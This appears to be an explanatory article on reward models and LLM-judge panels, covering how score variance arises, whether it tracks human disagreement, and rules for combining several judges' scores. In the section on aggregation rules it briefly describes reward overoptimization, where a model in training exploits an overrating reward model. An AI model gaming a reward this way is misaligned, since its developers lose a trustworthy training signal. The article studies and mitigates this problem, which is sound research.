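# Distributional reward models, multiple judges, and whether ensemble variance tracks human disagreement

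## What is a judge's score, and what can its variance mean?

Developers train large language models partly on scores. A model writes an answer to a prompt, a second model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a model for scoring because a training run produces far more answers than people could read. This second model usually returns one number per answer, even for an answer that only half the public would like. Distributional methods also capture the spread of scores. A developer either collects scores from several models and records their mean and variance, or trains a single model to output a distribution of scores. Developers hope that a large variance marks the answers on which people disagree, but whether it does depends on where the variance comes from.

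A completion is one answer from the model under training or test. A rater is a person who scores or compares completions.

### From a choice between two answers to a training signal

A reward model takes a prompt and a completion and returns a number, the reward. Its training data usually consist of comparisons: a rater reads two completions of the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

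P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the two rewards, and logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for measuring reward uncertainty, describes training as minimising the average of −log logistic(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the dataset. The loss on a comparison is 0.13 if the model scores the chosen completion 2 higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 lower.

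The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary, and adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction. The formula also doesn't distinguish disagreement from indifference. A predicted 50% can mean that half the raters firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, or that no rater has a preference and they all guess.

Raters can also score one completion at a time, often on a scale from 1 to 5. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trains on ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, then combines the attribute scores into one reward by a weighted sum. A rating of 4 can be interpreted without comparing the completion to another, though some raters score more generously than others.

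An LLM judge is a general language model that a developer prompts to score or compare completions, and it needs no training on preference data. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, defines a single judgment as a random draw that depends on the question, the completions, the wording of the evaluation prompt and the settings. The settings include the judge model, the order of the completions and the sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is. The result is a verdict (A, B or tie) or a score.

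The simplest use of a score is best-of-N sampling: generate N completions and keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes a group of completions for one prompt and each receives a reward. *PEAR* (2025) gives the central step:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

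The update makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Other reinforcement learning methods train a separate model, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. GRPO doesn't need a critic because it compares the completions in a group with each other (*SVoT*, 2026). It also limits the size of each update and penalises drift away from a reference model.

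If four completions score 2, 3, 3 and 4, the mean is 3, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. A harsher judge that scores them 1, 2, 2 and 3 produces the same advantages, because only differences within the group matter. Even small differences can produce large advantages, because the formula divides by the standard deviation. Scores of 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 and 3.1, for example, give the last completion an advantage of 1.73. If that 0.1 difference is sampling noise, the model still trains on the full advantage.

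### What can vary

A researcher can obtain a variance by calling the same judge repeatedly with the same prompt. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly compare two models' fixed answers to 500 prompts. The temperature was zero, which is meant to remove chance. The overall score moved by about one point out of 100, but the outcome (win, loss or tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts, mostly near-ties. At higher temperatures, the variance depends heavily on the temperature chosen. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay scoring, the temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated calls, depending on the judge.

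Rewording the judge's instructions or swapping the order of the answers produces a second kind of spread. When Yagubyan tried an equivalent prompt template on ten questions with two judges, the majority verdict changed in a quarter of cases. In Yorke's experiment, the share of prompts whose outcome changed was 6.7 percentage points higher with instructions that put accuracy first than with plain reruns. It was 28.2 points higher with a shorter prompt that asked for the verdict without reasoning and dropped some other instructions. Yorke's changes are more than paraphrases, since they partly change the question the judge is asked. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated calls with one fixed prompt don't capture this kind of spread. Anyone deploying a judge has to choose one phrasing and accept the error that comes with it.

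Several LLM judges that score the same completion form a judge panel, and the variance of their scores is the ensemble variance. Different judges agree less than one judge does with itself. Yorke measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Reruns of GPT-4.1 reached 0.763 with one another, while GPT-4.1 reached 0.549 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.435 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. (The comparisons between judges came from an earlier, less controlled set of single runs.)

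Judges' scores differ partly because some judges are harsher than others. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimates that fixed differences in harshness make up more than 94% of the variance of a model's average score on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, in the default set-up. For individual scores the share looks much smaller. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) attributes 8.7% of score variance to the identity of the judge, 1.2% to the prompting strategy and 5.6% to the combination of the two. The two papers' figures are compatible because averaging over many chat prompts cancels the variation between prompts but not a judge's harshness. The 5.6% also means that a new prompting strategy can lower one judge's scores and barely change another's. The shares depend on the task too, with judge identity explaining 43.8% of the variance in summarisation and 0.6% in translation.

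An ensemble can also consist of reward models that a developer trains separately on the same data. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models, each a small scoring layer on one frozen copy of the language model Gemma 2B. Their rewards for identical prompts and completions had variances between 3 and 14. Raw variances like these are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary, so two models can make identical predictions while their rewards differ by ten points. The variances therefore don't necessarily show serious disagreement, even though a lead of 2 for one completion over another already implies 88% confidence. *RewardUQ* adds a term to the training objective that pulls rewards towards zero, and warns that practitioners often overlook this step.

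Human disagreement is the spread of independent ratings or preferences that different people give the same item. For a yes-or-no label, *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) computes it as p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who say yes. The result is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.25 when people split evenly. How much people disagree depends on what they are judging. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored the similarity of pairs of responses on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning.

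One person may also answer differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They repeated strong preferences more often (73.9%) than slight ones (58.6%). The raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* look steadier, since none of their repeat ratings moved by more than one point, but one point is a quarter of the length of a five-point scale. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply a stricter test and count a shift of 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent. In one dataset, about a fifth of the near-identical pairs rated by a single annotator failed this test. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that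 such answers express no preference at all, so a study that asks each rater once will count some of this noise as disagreement between people.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians divide uncertainty into two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels, and it remains no matter how much data there is.

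| What varies | What stays fixed | Kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls | Judge, prompt, completion | Mixed |
| Wording or order of the prompt | Judge, completion | Mixed |
| Judge model | Prompt, completion | Mixed |
| Training run of the reward model | Training data, completion | Epistemic |
| Rater | Question, completion | Aleatoric, with some measurement noise |
| Day on which one rater answers | Rater, question, completion | Aleatoric, mostly measurement noise |

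Variance across repeated calls belongs in the mixed category because its classification depends on what the score is supposed to estimate. It looks aleatoric because further calls won't make the individual calls agree. But a developer who treats the judge as an imperfect gauge of some true reward can regard the same randomness as ignorance about that reward, and *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classifies it as epistemic. Variance across rewordings combines a judge's lack of knowledge with real ambiguity in the question, and variance across a panel combines gaps in knowledge with different standards.

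Papers on reward models also differ on where to draw the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ* assumes that each completion has a single fixed reward and attributes all the aleatoric uncertainty to the random preference outcome in the Bradley-Terry model. Lou and colleagues train a reward model to predict a variance for each completion, which they call aleatoric, and they treat disagreement between several such models as epistemic. They concede that the two are usually hard to tell apart. For human annotations, *Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) separates disagreement between annotators, which it treats as a sign of real uncertainty in the item, from low reliability and low confidence, which it treats as signs of measurement noise.

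An ensemble's epistemic spread can be small where people disagree and large where they agree. Suppose 1,000 raters compare A with B and split 500 to 500. Every reward model with enough capacity will learn that the two rewards are equal, so the ensemble's predictions for this comparison barely vary, even though human disagreement is at its maximum. Now suppose a prompt covers an obscure topic that is almost absent from the training data. The reward models' predictions scatter, even though any competent reader would prefer the same answer.

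### Splitting a variance into parts

The law of total variance separates spread within judges from spread between them. If S is a score and J is the judge that gave it, then

Var(S) = E[Var(S | J)] + Var(E[S | J])

The first term is the average variance within a judge, and the second is the variance of the judges' means. Consider three judges that each score one completion twice on a scale from 1 to 5:

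| Judge | First call | Second call | Mean | Variance within the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The overall mean is 3, and each of the six scores is one point away from it, so the total variance is 1. The within-judge part is the average of the three judges' variances, (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33. The between-judge part is the variance of their mean scores, 4, 3 and 2, which is 0.67. One call per judge would not be enough to calculate this split.

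With only two calls per judge, some of the difference between the judges' means is luck. To estimate how the judges would differ over many calls, we first divide each sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of observations. This gives a variance of 0.67 within judges and 1 for their means. Because each mean averages two calls, call noise alone would contribute half of 0.67 to the variance of the means. Subtracting that leaves 0.67 between judges, so the variance between judges is equal to the variance within them, not twice as large as it first appeared.

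*RewardUQ* states the same law with a reward model's parameters in place of the judge and a human preference label in place of the score. In that setting, the between-model term is epistemic and the within-model term is aleatoric. Those names would be misleading in the table. Judge B's scores of 2 and 4 differ because of random decoding, and nothing in the arithmetic connects that to how people differ. The between-judge term is ambiguous too. If judge C is harsh in general, its low scores add about the same amount to every completion's variance, which doesn't help identify the completions people dispute. Judges may also share errors, so a panel can agree on completions that people dispute.

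None of the four machine spreads is human disagreement by definition, but one of them might still rise and fall with it, and researchers have begun to check. Ni and colleagues sample a model ten times on each item, compute the variance of its answers, and correlate that with the variance of the human labels across many items. Without human ratings of the same items, a panel's variance describes only the panel, and we can't tell whether it is larger on the completions that divide people.

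## What does a single judge call hide?

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, but most preference datasets don't show it. Their publishers collect one label per pair, or collect several and release only the combined result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual labels behind two public datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, for *Diverging Preferences* and counted how often raters preferred different answers.

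### How often raters take opposite sides

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of completions, and four raters compared each pair. Each rater chose one completion or declared a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, who scored every completion separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues therefore inferred the preferences from the scores, counting a difference of one point as slight and two or more as significant.

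Preferences count as diverging when raters prefer opposite completions and at least one preference is more than slight. About 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs meet this definition. Agreement between raters is low in both datasets. Weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the samples with high disagreement, so developers who train on it don't see the most contested pairs.

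The percentages depend partly on how many raters see each pair. If the public splits 80 to 20 on a pair and nobody declares a tie, four raters will disagree 59% of the time and three raters 48% of the time. Four raters will also agree by chance on one in eight of the pairs that split the public evenly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reduces this problem by collecting 25 ratings per item, with 15 completions and 10 pairs for each of 50 open-ended prompts. Its raters often disagreed too, and their votes tended to be closer to an even split than to unanimity.

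Raters still disagree when they have detailed instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 Korean speakers trained for half an hour, then scored answers from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer. The two raters of each answer gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time.

### Why they disagree

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

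| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One completion complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
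| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in a completion | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer, where neither choice is a mistake. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than 75% of the disagreements involve taste or different readings of the prompt, which contradicts the usual assumption that a dissenting label is noise.

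That conclusion rests on the researchers' own reading of the pairs. When three of them independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was moderate (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). The "errors" class covers mistakes in the completions, which some raters missed or forgave, but no category covers raters who misread the question or clicked at random. A reader can also find a plausible reason for almost any disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found people contradicting themselves on near-identical pairs, so some of the disagreement that looks like a difference in taste is probably noise.

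*Beyond the Binary* describes two situations in which users would disagree: when a prompt has several correct answers, and when the completions paraphrase each other. With paraphrases, many raters may have no real preference and guess.

### What happens to the disagreement in a scalar reward

Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, to test whether ordinary reward models reflect any of this. They trained Bradley-Terry models either on the majority vote for each pair or on every rater's label as a separate example. The table gives the average probability that each model assigned to the completion it scored higher, on pairs held out from training.

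| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority vote | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority vote | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Preferences diverge | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes was slightly more confident about contested pairs (probability 0.798, a reward lead of 1.37) than about agreed ones (0.786, a lead of 1.30). On HelpSteer2, confidence was somewhat lower for contested pairs, but still far from the 0.5 that would indicate an even split.

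The majority vote is an obvious culprit, because it turns a 3–1 split into the same label as a 4–0 split. Training on every label separately keeps the dissenting votes, but it didn't solve the problem. For one type of reward model, the algebra explains why. Zhang and colleagues also trained regression models on the HelpSteer2 scores, which minimise the squared distance between the reward r and each rater's score s. If n raters give a completion an average score of m, then

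sum of (s − r)² = sum of (s − m)² + n(m − r)²

The first term on the right measures the raters' disagreement and doesn't depend on r, so training pulls r towards m regardless of the spread. The model learns a reward of 3 from scores of 1, 1, 5 and 5, just as it would from scores of 3, 3, 3 and 3.

The Bradley-Terry result is harder to explain. If a share p of raters prefers A, and A's reward lead over B is d, the average loss on the pair is

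−p log logistic(d) − (1 − p) log logistic(−d)

This loss is lowest when logistic(d) = p. A 2–2 split should teach the model a lead of 0 and a 3–1 split a lead of 1.10, while a 4–0 vote pushes the lead up without limit. A model that predicted vote shares well on new pairs would be less confident about contested pairs. Instead, training on every label lowered the MultiPref model's confidence almost everywhere by a similar amount, from 0.786 to 0.669 on agreed pairs and from 0.798 to 0.663 on diverging ones.

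One possible reason is that the features raters disagree about are also preferred on average. For example, raters on average prefer longer answers, although individuals disagree about length. A model that learns to reward length will give its widest margins to the pairs that differ most in length, and raters will disagree about many of those pairs. This would fit the bottom row of the table, where raters had significant preferences on both sides and the models were more confident than on diverging pairs in general. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

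One study tested whether a small reward gap could signal that a pair is contested. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is chance. The scalar models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, whether they were trained on majority votes or on every label. A model from the same study that also predicts a variance did better than chance.

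### What happens to it in a single verdict

An LLM judge might do better, since it can declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the same kinds of pairs, using a standard comparison prompt from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, and recorded how often it picked a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agree on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters call a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
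| Preferences diverge | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge declared more ties when raters were indifferent, but its verdicts carry almost no information about whether raters were divided. On MultiPref, it picked a winner about as often when raters diverged as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues would like an evaluator to declare a tie on contested pairs. That would stop it from taking sides, but a tie, like a Bradley-Terry prediction of 50%, can also mean that raters are indifferent.

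The side the judge takes is also predictable. When raters disagreed about a pair in which one completion complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge chose the complying completion 68.4% of the time and the refusal 18.4%. When both completions refused, the judge preferred refusals that encouraged the user to seek professional help, and flat statements of inability lost 70.7% of the time. When a prompt was ambiguous, the judge gave completions that covered several readings an average score of 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for those that asked the user to clarify.

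These habits affect benchmark results. Zhang and colleagues used one of their distributional reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to score answers to real users' prompts. In 21 of them, some models complied while others refused, and the judge favoured compliance every time. A model asked for clarification on six other prompts and lost on five. The samples are small, but a developer whose model refuses whenever some users would object can expect it to lose points for refusing.

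### What the judge computes before it prints a score

A single call produces more information than the score it prints. Before a language model writes each token (a word, part of a word, or a digit), it computes a probability for every possible next token. If the judge's software exposes these probabilities, a developer can read those of the digits just before the judge writes its rating and rescale them to add up to 1. This gives a distribution over scores. The usual setting prints the most likely digit, the mode, and discards the rest.

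Suppose a judge that scores from 1 to 5 puts a probability of 0.45 on "2" and 0.55 on "5". It prints "5". The mean is

0.45 × 2 + 0.55 × 5 = 3.65

and the variance is 0.45 × (2 − 3.65)² + 0.55 × (5 − 3.65)² = 2.23, which makes the standard deviation 1.49. Now suppose that a second completion gets 0.9 on "4" and 0.1 on "5". It prints "4" and has a mean of 4.1. The printed scores favour the first completion and the means favour the second. The printed score is also fragile. If the two probabilities of the first completion swap places, its printed score falls from 5 to 2, while its mean only falls from 3.65 to 3.35.

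*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mean and mode of that distribution for GPT-4o and three small open models. Each judge had to identify the better of two completions in pairs from RewardBench and MT-Bench, which have human-checked labels. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. On RewardBench, when judges scored each completion separately on a nine-point scale without giving reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

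Most of the gain comes from breaking ties. Llama-3.1-8B printed the same score for both completions in 35% of the RewardBench pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the mean identified the better completion 69% of the time. That alone would add about 6.7 (0.35 × 0.19) of the 7.1 percentage points gained. Where the printed scores differed, the mode was about as accurate as the mean.

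A finer scale does not eliminate ties. On a scale of 1 to 99, the printed scores still tied in 24% of pairs for Llama-3.1-8B and 20% for GPT-4o. Judges tend to give round numbers. In one setting, GPT-4o gave an average probability of 0.036 to each multiple of 5 and 0.002 to each number next to a multiple of 5.

The probabilities also help when a judge compares two completions. Judges tend to favour the completion in one position, so developers often make a second call with the order reversed. If the judge picks A in one order and B in the other, the printed verdicts cancel out. But if it gives A a probability of 0.9 in the first order and 0.4 in the second, the average is 0.65 and A wins. Combining the distributions before picking a winner raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench from 56.7% to 73.1%, in a set-up where the judge wrote out its reasoning and could declare ties.

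### Written reasoning narrows the distribution

Developers often ask a judge to write out its reasoning before it gives a score (chain-of-thought prompting). Wang and colleagues found that this narrows the distribution of the judge's scores. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.82 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.31 with it. Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.81 to 0.48.

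This happens because the probabilities of the digits depend on the explanation the judge has already written, such as that an answer is thorough but too long. The judge could equally have written another explanation, which might have led to a different score. In terms of the law of total variance, the digits' probabilities include only the variance within one line of reasoning, not the variance between lines of reasoning. A developer could recover the missing variance by sampling many explanations and pooling the scores, but that takes many calls, and Wang and colleagues didn't try it.

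The narrower distribution often came with lower accuracy. When the judges gave numerical scores and the researchers took the mean, leaving out the reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of 40 cases. Reasoning did help the small judges when they had to name a winner without scoring the completions. Prometheus-2-7B, for example, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% accuracy on MT-Bench without it. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per set-up, and none of their judges was trained to reason at length before answering, so newer judges may behave differently.

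### Whose uncertainty it is

The judgment distribution describes one model's uncertainty about which score to write. A probability of 0.55 on "5" doesn't mean that 55% of people would give the answer a 5. GPT-4o's standard deviation fell by more than half when it had to explain its judgment, although the completions and the public's opinions of them were the same. The preference for multiples of 5 likewise reflects how the model writes numbers.

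The shape of a judge's distribution can also differ from that of public opinion. If half the public loves an answer and half dislikes it, their ratings form two peaks. The example with 0.45 on "2" and 0.55 on "5" has two peaks, but real judges rarely produce such a distribution on a short scale. Wang and colleagues measured how much probability one must add to a distribution to leave it with a single peak, as a share of the new total. The example scores 0.47 on this measure. GPT-4o averaged at most 0.012 on the nine-point scale, so it almost always spread its probability around one score. That spread could still be wider for contested answers, and Wang and colleagues found that it correlated with the spread of human judgments, though mostly weakly.

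## How are several judges' scores combined into a mean and a variance?

A judge panel returns several scores for each completion, but best-of-N sampling and GRPO both need a single reward. Suppose five judges score two answers to one prompt from 1 to 5. Answer A gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3, which gives a mean of 3.8 and a variance of 0.16. Answer B gets 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, which gives a mean of 4.2 and a variance of 2.56. Four of the five judges score B higher, so the choice between A and B depends on how much weight the fifth judge's score gets.

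### Means, minimums and penalties

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the first three rules below on ensembles of reward models. *RewardUQ* uses the fourth, the lower confidence bound. The same formulas work for judges, with m as the mean of their scores and v as the variance.

| Rule | Formula | A | B | Higher reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
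| Mean | m | 3.8 | 4.2 | B |
| Minimum | lowest score | 3 | 1 | A |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | m − λv | 3.72 | 2.92 | A |
| Lower confidence bound, k = 0.4 | m − k√v | 3.64 | 3.56 | A |

Averaging the scores relies on the judges' errors roughly cancelling. Coste and colleagues warn that if one member of the ensemble overrates a kind of answer, the model in training can still exploit that error, because the mean keeps part of it.

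The minimum overrates a completion only if every judge does. It ignores all the other scores, so B would still get 1 if a hundred other judges had given it a 5. Adding a judge can lower the minimum but never raise it, so larger panels tend to give lower rewards.

The variance penalty is based on the assumption that disagreement signals an inflated score. Coste and colleagues had in mind a single faulty reward model that rates a bad answer highly while the others don't. But the variance is the same whether the outlier is high or low. Scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 have a variance of 2.56, as does B, where the outlier is low.

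The right λ depends on the scale of the scores. In the example, A wins whenever λ is above 0.17. Converting the same scores to a scale from 0 to 1 changes the means to 0.7 and 0.8 and the variances to 0.01 and 0.16. With λ still at 0.5, B wins by 0.72 to 0.695. The lower confidence bound avoids this reversal because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the differences between scores. Papers also compute the variance differently. Coste and colleagues divide the squared deviations by the number of scores, as here, while *RewardUQ* divides by one less than that number, which makes the variance of five scores 25% larger.

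The lower confidence bound uses the panel's standard deviation as the uncertainty about one true reward. If that uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the true reward has a 66% chance of being above the bound for k = 0.4 and a 95% chance for k = 1.64. *RewardUQ* also adds the same amount to the mean to get an upper bound, and counts a comparison as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap. With k = 0.4, A's interval (3.64 to 3.96) is inside B's (3.56 to 4.84), so this comparison isn't confident.

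### Weighting judges and masking completions

A developer can also trust some judges more than others. If several estimates are unbiased and independent, with normal errors of known size, the most precise way to combine them is to weight each by one over its variance. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, adapt this to LLM judges. They use the mean e_j and variance v_j of each judge's distribution over the scores 1 to 5. Then

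weight w_j = 1/(1 + v_j)

reward = sum of w_j e_j / sum of w_j

They also divide the result by 5 to keep the reward at or below 1. The 1 in the denominator of the weight prevents division by zero when a judge's uncertainty is zero.

If all five judges are certain of their scores for B, each has a weight of 1 and the result is the plain mean, 4.2. If the fifth judge instead prints "1" but puts a probability of 0.75 on "1" and 0.25 on "5", its mean is 2, its variance is 3 and its weight is 0.25. The weighted mean is then 4.82, compared with 4.4 without weights. The rule assumes that judges with narrow distributions are accurate. This is doubtful, because having a judge write out its reasoning narrows its distribution and often makes it less accurate.

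Liu, Harrington and colleagues combine the weights with a mask, which removes contested completions from the update. Their measure of disagreement is

d = (highest score − lowest score) / (5 − 1)

If d exceeds a threshold τ, they replace the completion's reward with the mean reward of the unmasked completions in its group, so the completion's GRPO advantage is zero. A has d = 0.25 and B has d = 1. With τ = 0.30, the model would learn from A and ignore B.

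The authors chose τ by trying several values. The best threshold masked about 5% of completions in a medical run and 24% in a science run with a different pair of judges. These thresholds suit panels of two, because adding judges can widen the gap between the highest and lowest scores but never narrow it, so a larger panel would mask more completions at the same τ.

### What the lone 1 could mean

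The fifth judge may have misread the question or made some other mistake, in which case B deserves about a 5 and a penalty wrongly favours A. The 1 may instead reflect a minority taste. If one user in five would give B a 1, the mean of 4.2 is accurate, and penalising B means choosing an answer that nobody loves or hates. Or the fifth judge may be the only one to notice a fault, such as a dangerous drug dose, in which case B deserves a 1.

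The five scores are identical in all three cases, and every rule in the table uses only the scores. Each rule therefore gives all three cases the same reward, whatever the value of λ. Telling the cases apart requires other evidence, such as the judges' explanations, their record on similar questions, or human ratings.

Some evidence suggests that lone low scores deserve attention. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on 366 faulty student programs and compared their verdicts with those of human experts. Most models accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, while rejecting feedback whenever at least four models objected caught 30.9%.

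That rule also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. Only about 7.5% of all the feedback was invalid, so these rates imply that roughly a third of the rejected feedback was invalid. An objection from four judges therefore made a fault much more likely, but most of the feedback rejected this way was still valid. Jain and colleagues also needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold.

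Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the best voting rule depends on whether most judges share the same errors or only a small group does. They recommend using a small set of trusted examples to choose the rule. Masking avoids siding with any judge, but Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that their mask could discard a completion in which one judge correctly spots a safety problem.

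A developer can also use the variance without turning it into a penalty. They can train a reward model to predict both numbers in the pair (4.2, 2.56), or send B to a human reviewer if its variance is high. *RewardUQ* lists other uses, including choosing which comparisons people should label next and weighting the examples in a preference dataset. Some methods add a bonus for uncertainty, so that the model being trained explores answers whose rewards are poorly known.

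### One formula behind three of the rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty from a single expression. It uses distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst plausible distribution instead of the expected one.

Let p be the distribution of rewards r for one completion. For a panel, each judge's score has probability 1/K, where K is the number of judges. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to lower the average reward, but pays a price for moving away from p. The price is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(Q‖p), which is the average of log(Q/p) under Q. It is zero when Q equals p and positive otherwise. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

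effective reward = minimum over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }

To solve this, define a distribution that shifts probability towards low rewards:

Q*(r) = p(r) exp(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[exp(−r/β)]

Taking the logarithm of Q* and rearranging gives, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) = −β log C + β KL(Q‖Q*)

The last term is never negative and is zero when Q = Q*, so the minimum is

effective reward = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

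Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

effective reward = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

The first two terms are the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), and for a normal distribution all later terms are zero. As β grows, the adversary can afford less change and the effective reward approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the minimum. The example shows how well the two-term approximation works:

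| β | λ | A, exact | A, approximate | B, exact | B, approximate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 3.79 | 3.79 | 4.06 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.70 | 3.72 | 2.54 | 2.92 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 3.38 | 3.48 | 1.40 | −0.92 |

The approximation is good for A but poor for B, whose scores are far from normally distributed. At β = 0.25, it gives B a reward below the bottom of the scale. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation as a default, because the higher-order terms are hard to estimate from a small panel. For scores on a fixed scale, the exact formula looks safer because its result is never below the lowest judge's score, though with few judges it tends to give too high a reward.

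Hahami and colleagues also propose a value for λ. In reinforcement learning, the penalty for drift from the reference model is usually also a KL divergence, with a weight called β. They set the two weights equal, which gives λ without any tuning. They admit that they do this for simplicity, and the resulting λ can be extreme. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in some of their reinforcement learning runs, which would imply λ = 50. In best-of-N sampling, they found that λ = 0.5 worked best. Hahami and colleagues did not test their value experimentally.

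The mathematics doesn't determine whether uncertainty should lower the reward. The same paper derives an optimistic formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], by averaging over the possible rewards instead of imagining an adversary. With β = 1, it gives A 3.86 and B 4.78. The pessimistic version makes sense if the variance reflects ignorance about one true reward, because a model could exploit that ignorance during training. If the variance reflects differences in taste, there is no single true reward, and the penalty steers the model away from answers that divide people.

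### Correcting for harsh and lenient judges

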